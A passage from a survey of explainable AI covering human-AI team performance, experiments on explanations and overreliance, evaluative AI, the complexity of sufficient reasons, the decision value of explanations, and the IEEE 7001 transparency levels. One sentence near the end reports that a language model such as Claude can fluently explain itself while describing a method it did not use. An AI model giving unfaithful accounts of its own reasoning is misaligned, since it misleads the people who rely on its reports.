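Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to rely on the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. People scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI on the reviews, and 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI on the birds. If this explanation is right, people will be worst at judging advice from the systems that outperform them, which are the ones they have most reason to consult.

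### Experiments with language models

These experiments mostly used older classifiers or simulated systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

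This time, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. Explanations may have helped people judge the AI's answers. But they may also have made people more willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were, which would produce the same result. The analysis did not separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

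Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and noticed that explanations, sources and contradictions affected how much people relied on it. They then gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

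Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers prepared in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. An explanation here was a paragraph of reasons to believe the answer, and it did not necessarily describe how a model had reached that answer. The first two rows of the table show the share of participants who submitted the same answer as Theta. The last row shows participants' accuracy, averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

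| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that included sources.

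Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The explanations would also have looked better if the chatbot had been right more than half the time, for the reason given in the invented example.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes", but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. However, the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will get fewer of these warnings.

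### Why explanations often fail to help

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, which most explanations do not. If a system predicts that a loan applicant will default, a feature attribution may show the loan officer that debt counted heavily, but she still cannot check whether the applicant will default. They add that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, so a better attribution would not solve her problem.

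In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. People could therefore check the suggestion by following the route, which in a large maze is much easier than finding the way out unaided.

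The five studies had 731 participants. The first, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the suggested exit, they relied on wrong suggestions more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where checking the route saved the most work. In further studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to use than a highlighted route because people had to match each word to the maze.

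These results support Fok and Weld, but the maze was a favourable case. A highlighted route is either valid or not, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious mistake.

Another proposed reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues behaved much like this. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, they rated the justification for its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them more confident in their own final answers, whether or not Theta was right. Finally, explanations discouraged follow-up questions, which might have led participants to check. After a right answer alone, 71 per cent wanted to ask one, but only 28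 per cent did when the answer came with an explanation.

However, people respond to an explanation's content as well as its presence. Contradictions made a difference in that experiment, and easily checked routes worked better than written directions in the mazes.

The third proposed reason is that people do not engage with explanations closely enough to use them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants could have compared the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph and noticed that one was missing. About half of the people without AI found the right ingredient, but hardly any of those who received immediate advice found it when the AI was wrong.

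Vasconcelos and colleagues explain such behaviour as a choice, often unconscious, that depends on costs and benefits. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

B·(q − a) > c

Here B is the value of a right answer to the person, q is the probability of being right after checking, a is the probability that the AI is right, and c is the time and effort that checking takes. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, and checking always finds it. Checking is then worth up to 2 cents of effort if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but only up to 0.2 cents if it is right 98 per cent of the time. People therefore have less reason to check a system as it improves, unless the stakes also rise.

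The maze studies tested several parts of this account. Overreliance fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to understand. The account also helps explain the results on reviews, because checking the highlights against the text takes about as much effort as judging the review directly.

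The effort of checking an AI's advice does not fully explain why people follow it when it is wrong. Cognitive forcing gave people time to think or made them choose for themselves first, but when the AI was wrong, they still did worse than people who had never seen its advice. A wrong suggestion can apparently influence people even after they have thought about the problem themselves.

The three reasons are compatible. When an answer is hard to check, people tend not to check it and instead judge it by whether it comes with a fluent explanation. A designer who wants to reduce overreliance should therefore first look for an easy way to check the answer. If there is none, adding an explanation is likely to increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

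### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems should stop recommending a single answer and justifying it. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person considers several possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each, so there is no recommendation to simply accept. A doctor, for example, could ask what in an image supports or counts against melanoma without first seeing the system's diagnosis.

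One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence:

weight(h, e) = log₂ [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e | not h) is the probability of seeing it if h is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, an irregular border appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 15 per cent of other skin marks. It is four times as likely with melanoma, so its weight is +2. An even colour appears in 20 per cent of melanomas and 40 per cent of other marks, so its weight is −1. If the features are independent within each group, the weights for a mark with both add up to +1, and the odds of melanoma double. Odds of 1 to 9 would become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 per cent. A doctor could use these weights to see both sides of a case and how strong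 each piece of evidence is.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in experiments with people. Participants who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than those who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than those who got a recommendation to reject correct help. The gain in accuracy matters more than the drop in reliance, because people could rely less on the AI just by ignoring it. Miller helped test his own proposal, so independent experiments would strengthen the evidence.

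The recommendation itself may be part of the problem. Bansal and colleagues also showed some participants evidence for two competing answers, but together with the AI's recommendation, and accuracy did not improve. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the approach to photographs of skin marks, showing evidence for and against different diagnoses.

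Evaluative AI takes more effort to use, because the user has to weigh the evidence every time. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale. The method also depends on evidence that is faithful to the data and the model. Even then, a doctor who already favours one diagnosis could still look only at the evidence that supports it.

Another alternative is to divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI classified the images on which it was expected to do better than a person, and passed the rest to a person. Together they were right 84 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory too. Dividing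 the work avoids overreliance on advice because the person no longer receives any. But nobody then reviews the cases the AI keeps, so mistakes it makes with high confidence are missed unless someone checks the system in another way.

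## How much explanation is enough

A designer who explains a system's outputs has to choose how much to include. A short explanation may leave out the detail that would have revealed an error, while a long one may make that detail hard to find. The amount of explanation can mean how many factors it names, how much of the model's behaviour it covers, or how much work the reader has to do.

### Measures of amount

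The loan rule shows that these measures do not rise and fall together. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with good income, bad debt and a bad record scores 40, so the lender refuses the loan. All four explanations in the table are true. The last column shows how many of the eight possible decisions a reader could work out from the explanation and the applicant's score.

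| Explanation | Factors named | Decisions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: good debt alone would have secured the loan | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficient reason: the lender refuses everyone with bad debt and a bad record | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution against the all-good reference: income 0, debt −30, record −30 | 3 | 2 |
| Whole rule: the lender approves everyone with at least two good inputs | 3 | 8 |

The counterfactual, the sufficient reason and the attribution include different numbers of factors, but each lets the applicant work out only two of the eight decisions. The whole rule lets the applicant work out all eight and is just as quick to read. The lender's formula would too, but the applicant would have to do the arithmetic.

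How much readers can learn from an explanation also depends on what they already know. Someone who knows that a good input never lowers the score can work out four decisions from the counterfactual and three from the attribution, but still only two from the sufficient reason.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) calls coverage "completeness" and defines it as how well an explanation generalises to other cases. Nobody can list every case for a model with many inputs, so researchers need an indirect measure. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, rank inputs by how much knowing each one helps to predict the model's output. They fit a single simple model to a whole dataset of inputs and outputs:

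C(x) ≈ F(Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

C(x) is the original model's output for case x, and G is the best guess when no inputs are known. The sum runs over the known inputs, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is how far the value of input j should shift the guess. If the model chooses between classes, F converts the total into a probability. At each step of fitting, the method hides a random selection of inputs, so the simple model learns to make reasonable guesses from partial information.

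A developer could use such a ranking to decide where to cut off a list of factors. In the applicant's case, bad debt makes a refusal likely, her bad record makes it certain, and her good income then adds nothing. But like LIME's linear model, the formula cannot fully represent inputs that matter only in combination.

### Finding the smallest sufficient reason

Bad debt and a bad record together form the smallest sufficient reason for refusing the applicant. Neither is enough alone, because an applicant with only one bad input scores at least 60 and gets the loan.

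The stricter lender gives most of the credit for debt and record only when both are good. Bad debt alone is then a sufficient reason for refusal, because nobody with bad debt can score more than 45. But the counterfactual is longer, because the applicant would have to improve both her debt and her record. The right number of factors therefore depends on the model as well as on the kind of explanation. A fixed limit, such as the US practice of naming up to four reasons for a refusal, may be too high for some cases and too low for others.

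Finding a smallest sufficient reason by brute force means trying every set of facts about the applicant. For each set, the computer holds those facts fixed, tries every combination of values for the others, and checks whether the decision ever changes. This takes 3³ = 27 checks for three yes-or-no facts and 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, for 30.

A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, but *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that for some kinds of model the problem is hard in general:

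| Model | Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Deciding whether one with at most k facts exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a weighted sum compared with a threshold) | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a perceptron, a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and test the top k. If those are not sufficient, no other set of k inputs is.

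This shortcut fails for a decision tree, because the importance of one input can depend on the others. Finding an explanation within a given length is an NP-complete problem for a tree. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Developers often choose decision trees because people can read them, but the shortest explanation of a tree's decision can still be hard to find.

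For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard, because a single exception among all the combinations of the remaining inputs would refute it. To find the smallest reason, the computer searches through sets of facts and, for each set, searches for an exception. The label Σ₂ᵖ-complete describes problems with this nested structure.

These results concern the worst case, and many real models may be easier to explain. Developers can also settle for a reason that contains nothing unnecessary, even if a shorter one exists. To find one, they start with all the facts about the applicant, remove one at a time, and put it back if the rest are no longer sufficient for the decision. With a decision tree, this takes one quick check per fact.

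### How much people can take in

A short explanation can also be hard to use. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examines two ways of simplifying an explanation. A designer can reduce its completeness by leaving out parts of the system, or its soundness by describing the system less truthfully, for example as if it used a simpler model.

The study's 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to songs chosen by a recommender that found people with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to pick the songs. The soundest explanations described this collection of trees, while the least sound described a single rule about one feature of the songs. The most complete explanations showed 15 similar listeners, how certain the recommender was, and a chart of the whole process. The least complete showed only five listeners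 and left out the certainty and the chart.

Kulesza and colleagues scored people's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the recommender from the number of correct ones. People who received the fullest explanations took three of the top four scores, and only they correctly described how the recommender chose songs. Most of those who received a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest to overwhelm people.

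Completeness helped more than soundness, and some of the additional information also made people feel the explanations were more worth the effort. Very unsound explanations were simpler but took more mental effort, and people lost trust in them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adds that participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

Only about four people saw each of the four versions of the explanation. A researcher also asked them after every song why the system had recommended it, which gave them more reason to study the explanations than ordinary listeners would have.

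Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much complexity hinders people's use of explanations in a larger study. They recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions. Participants read sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect whether the recommendation was right.

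New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one newly defined concept to five added about 20 seconds to the time people spent on a question, or roughly six seconds per concept. Going from two lines of rules to ten added only about one second per line. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made no significant difference. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) recommends length as a first approximation of how hard an explanation is to process, but these results suggest that designers should consider the number of new concepts before length.

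Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were written out within the rules, even though named concepts make the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan.

People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about the effect of a change than to predict a recommendation, and they made more errors. A lender that gives a loan applicant its rules leaves her to answer this kind of question herself, while a counterfactual explanation tells her what change would have secured the loan.

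None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed and could spend longer on harder questions. A loan officer with only a few minutes per application might make more mistakes, but the study did not test this.

### When more detail makes people worse at spotting errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed how many dollars it added or subtracted for each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

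The clear model with two features was the easiest to understand, as measured by how well people could predict its output. However, on ordinary apartments, people followed its advice no more closely than they followed the advice of an unexplained model with eight features. Following the clear model more closely would have helped them, because its estimates were better than theirs.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the clear model corrected this error less than those who saw only the predictions.

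One possible reason is that, in the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those with the clear model guessed more accurately, so they had an inflated price in mind. The fourth experiment removed this step, but the clear model still did harm. The harm disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that the details of the model had distracted people from those of the apartment. In the third experiment, where the clear model did no harm, participants had priced every apartment before they saw the model.

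A short, relevant warning therefore helped more than a full account of the model. The clear model with eight features gave people the most information and had the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. In the main test of length, some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

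People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so those probabilities contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

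Wording could convey some of the model's certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, however, probably because few of them knew enough about the subjects to improve on the model's answer.

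This study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. A newer study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

The recommender study supports fuller explanations and the apartment study supports shorter ones, but the participants had different tasks. Kulesza and colleagues asked people to describe a system, so more information about it helped. Most people in the apartment study had to estimate a price, and information about the model competed for their attention with information about the apartment. Even within that study, participants who saw the clear model with two features were the best at predicting its output and among the worst at noticing its mistakes.

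### The value of an explanation for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The analyst has to specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing one has a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, because it spares the patient an invasive procedure but leaves any disease undetected.

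Suppose that 30 per cent of patients have the disease and that doing no biopsy is worth 0.5. With no information about individual patients, a biopsy has an average payoff of 0.3, so the best policy is to do none and get 0.5. A doctor with perfect information would do a biopsy only on patients with the disease and get

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

An explanation can therefore add at most 0.15 to the best average payoff the doctor could get without information. If only 2 per cent of patients had the disease, the limit would be 0.01, and even an excellent explanation would hardly matter.

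Information usually falls somewhere between nothing and certainty. Guo and colleagues call any such information a signal, V, and calculate its value for an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state:

R(V) = average over signals v of [ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | V = v) ]

R(∅) = maxₐ E(u(a, s))

value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

E means the expected value. In R(V), the reasoner chooses the best action after seeing each signal, while in R(∅) the reasoner must choose one action for everyone. The table applies this to two invented signs a doctor might see on a scan.

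| Information | Best policy | Average payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no biopsies | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sign in 60% of patients with the disease and 30% of others | no biopsies | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sign in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of others | biopsy if the sign is present | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Perfect information | biopsy if the disease is present | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The weaker sign raises the probability of disease from 30 to 46 per cent, but a biopsy is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. The doctor learns something about the patient but would still not order a biopsy, so the sign has no value for this decision. The stronger sign raises the probability to 63 per cent, which is enough to justify a biopsy.

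### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

X stands for the inputs, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for the explanation. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell: if someone can produce one signal from another without further knowledge of the true state, the original signal is worth at least as much for any decision. Anyone with the inputs and the prediction can compute the explanation, so adding it cannot add value. It cannot reduce value either, because the person deciding can ignore it. The inputs and prediction are therefore worth the same with or without the explanation.

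By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the inputs does not need the model's prediction either. LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from the inputs and the model, so the result applies to them. It would not apply to an explanation that added outside information, such as a link to a source the reader had not seen.

Real doctors cannot extract everything relevant from an X-ray, and an explanation may help them use information that is already in front of them. Guo and colleagues therefore define three values that compare what people achieve with what they could achieve:

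| Value | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | the most that anyone could gain by using the inputs |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | the part of that gain not already reflected in people's own decisions, A |
| Behavioural | B₁ − B₀ | the difference in people's average payoff with the explanation (B₁) and without it (B₀) |

To calculate R(A), the analyst treats the decisions people make without the explanation as a signal and works out how well an ideal reasoner could do with that signal alone. Measuring B₁ and B₀ requires an experiment.

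Suppose an ideal reasoner could average a payoff of 0.62 using the patient's scan and records. The theoretic value is then 0.12. If doctors already act on the stronger sign in the earlier table, their decisions average 0.55 and the human-complementary value is 0.07. If an explanation raises their average to 0.57, its behavioural value is 0.02, so doctors still miss most of the 0.07 they could have gained.

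If a doctor knows something that the model does not, such as how the patient looks in person, an upper limit calculated from the inputs alone is too low. In such cases, Guo and colleagues add people's own decisions to the inputs when calculating the limit. The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation makes decisions worse.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given decision, so a researcher can calculate it before designing one. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues divide this value into the part an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone, R(Z) − R(∅), and the part that would still require the inputs, R(X) − R(Z). On real chest X-rays, where doing no biopsy was worth 0.5, they estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12. Showing a similar past case was more informative on its own than LIME or SHAP, but every explanation carried much less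 information than the full inputs.

The framework leads Guo and colleagues to disagree with Fok and Weld, who argued that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can also help indirectly. For instance, a loan officer may have noticed that the system is often wrong when it relies heavily on an applicant's postcode. If an attribution shows this reliance, she still can't verify the prediction, but she has a reason to doubt it. This works only if she has seen enough past cases to learn the pattern.

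The results depend on the payoffs, and doctors may disagree about how bad an unnecessary biopsy is. If not doing a biopsy were worth 0.9 in the earlier example, perfect information would add only 0.03. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest value. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another across the whole range, it is at least as informative for any decision about the same question.

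### Applying the framework to experiments

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier studies of people working with AI. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The payoff was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the behavioural value is the change in accuracy.

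| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews: highlighted words chosen by LIME | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake reviews: similar past examples | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake reviews: randomly highlighted words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Product reviews: four kinds of explanation | −0.02 to +0.01 | – |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But highlighting random words helped almost as much as highlighting the words LIME selected, and the intervals overlap. Much of the improvement may have come from something other than the content of the explanation. Comparing LIME only with no explanation would not have revealed this.

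On the product reviews, people's own decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. This advice is sensible, but they made the prediction after the results were known, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

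The calculations are also approximate. Because every review or X-ray is different, an ideal reasoner could appear perfect by memorising the correct answer for each one. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar cases and kept only groupings that also worked on cases they had set aside. A different way of grouping could give different values.

Their last test varied the amount of explanation. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. An auditor saw a prompt and a model's response, and had to decide which kind of training the model had received. The explanations described between one and five of the most important sparse autoencoder features.

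| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the auditor's accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

The first three features contained nearly all the useful information, so the value of the explanation to an ideal reasoner levelled off there. The auditor did not make full use of that information and continued to improve up to five features, where the 95 per cent interval was 0.03 to 0.05. The researchers tried no more than five, so the results do not show where the auditor would have stopped improving.

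Another language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of human auditors, and it had also written the feature descriptions. Fatigue and boredom do not affect its performance, and it may interpret its own descriptions better than a person would. The test shows how to look for the point where more explanation stops helping, but not how many features a human auditor should see.

### Enough for which decision

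An explanation is long enough when adding more would not improve the reader's decision enough to justify the extra effort. Applying this standard requires specifying the decision. The refused applicant may need a single counterfactual to choose what to change, or two if she wants to compare paying off her debt with repairing her record. A clerk checking whether the lender recorded her details correctly needs the sufficient reason, because correcting either of its two facts would reverse the refusal. An investigator checking how the lender treats everyone else needs the whole rule.

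People also want explanations for reasons other than better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that policymakers may demand a transparent model for court decisions to make sure it does not use race, directly or through a proxy. Field workers may need a rule they can apply themselves, and people may be more willing to adopt a simple model. The clear model distracted participants, but the researchers could see from its internals that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose its errors.

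Guo and colleagues can account for some of these reasons. They argue that any use of an explanation can be treated as a decision if the reader is uncertain about a question that has a true answer, such as whether a court's model uses race or which change would make a faulty model more accurate. They can also measure whether an explanation makes people's beliefs more accurate, using a score that is highest when people report what they really think.

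However, the framework does not account for every reason people want explanations. A person refused parole may want to know why even if she cannot appeal and would do nothing differently. She may feel that an official who keeps her in prison owes her a reason. Under the framework, this explanation would have a value of zero because it improves no decision. The framework can still be the right way to measure an explanation meant to help a doctor choose a treatment, but it cannot determine how much the parole board should tell her.

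## Who the explanation is for

When a parole board uses a risk score, the board, the prisoner and the score's developer want to know different things about it. The board has to decide whether to follow the score, which is a different problem from finding a fault in it. People also differ in what they can do with an explanation. The table shows both differences for a system that scores loan applications.

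| Audience | Question | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What in the model causes this error? | change the model |
| Operator, who keeps the system running | Is it still working as it did last month? | pause it or call the developer |
| User, such as a loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? | follow or overrule it |
| Affected person | Was the decision right, and what would change it? | contest it or apply again |
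| Assessor, before release | Is the system good enough for this use? | approve it, reject it or demand changes |
| Investigator, after something goes wrong | What happened, and why? | establish the cause and recommend changes |
| Regulator | Does the lender treat all its applicants lawfully? | order changes or impose penalties |
| Public | Should lenders use such systems at all? | support them, oppose them or borrow elsewhere |

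The loan officer, the applicant and the investigator ask about particular decisions, so a local explanation can help them. The others mostly ask how the system behaves over many decisions. A regulator could read a thousand faithful counterfactual explanations of refusals without learning whether the lender refuses one ethnic group more often than another.

### Sorting people by role, knowledge or goal

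Many classifications sort people by role, and Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) review several of them in *Explainable AI*. Langer and colleagues (2021), for example, listed 28 things that people want from explanations, such as fairness and confidence, and matched them to users, developers, regulators and affected parties. Other researchers merged earlier lists, including one by Tomsett and colleagues (2018), into about ten groups ranging from AI researchers to ethicists. IBM built a demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist.

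Hoffman and colleagues point out that many of these classifications by role are speculative, even though roles are easy to identify. They interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had built or used AI systems, and all but two had held more than one role. Someone who develops a system may also train its users, and needs different explanations for each job. Some interviewees needed to understand a system well enough to explain it to others. They wanted to know how it fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they needed access to engineers and vendors they trusted. Only about half of all the interviewees said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, so these results may not apply to loan applicants or patients.

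Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, add knowledge and goals to the classification:

| Group | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | low | high | debug and improve the model |
| Doctors, bankers and other users | high | low | make decisions with its outputs |
| Auditors and compliance officers | medium | medium | check fairness, robustness and compliance |
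| Patients, customers and other affected people | low | low | understand, contest or trust decisions |

They use these differences to suggest methods for each group, such as sparse autoencoders for developers and counterfactual explanations for users, auditors and affected people. They present these matches as starting points, since people in the same group, such as two doctors, may differ greatly in experience and in the time they have.

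The "low" ratings for affected people leave out what they know about their own circumstances. A loan applicant may know nothing about banking but still know better than the lender whether she has paid off a debt. She can use that knowledge if the explanation names the debt, but not if it only describes the model in simple words. It therefore makes sense to base an explanation's content on the reader's question and possible actions, and its wording on what the reader knows. This also works for people with several roles. A developer auditing a model needs an answer to the auditor's question, but can read it in technical language.

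### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

The engineers' association IEEE has made the most explicit attempt to set how much explanation each audience should get. Its *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), known as IEEE 7001, covers robots and vehicles as well as software such as medical recommender systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action or decision, in a form meaningful to the recipient.

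The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. On the scale for accident investigators, each level adds to the one below. In an abridged version for robots, level 1 requires a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of its sensor readings, commands and movements. Level 3 puts the log in a standard format and adds the robot's high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log.

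For users, the levels mostly change the form of the explanation. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, asked designers how hard each level would be to provide:

| Level | What users receive | Designers who called it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | little or nothing | – |
| 1 | accessible information about how the system works in general and in typical scenarios | 6 of 32 |
| 2 | interactive training material | 16 of 32 |
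| 3 | a brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | 11 of 31 |
| 4 | a brief explanation, on request, of what the system does in a given situation | 12 of 31 |
| 5 | a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | 26 of 32 |

An assessor checks whether a system has the feature that a level requires, so the levels do not measure how much people understand. A robot can have a button that answers "why did you just do that?" even if its answers are not faithful. Winfield and colleagues considered such a button beyond the state of the art when they wrote the draft. A language model can now answer the question fluently, but the answer may describe a method the model did not use, as Claude's account of its own addition showed.

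Levels also can't be compared between groups, since level 3 is an explanation on request for users but a kind of log for investigators. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" without listing its level for each group would be misleading.

Designers are supposed to choose the levels according to the risks. In an invented example, a company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators. It decides not to record the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in making designers justify leaving out a level, since others can then challenge the justification.

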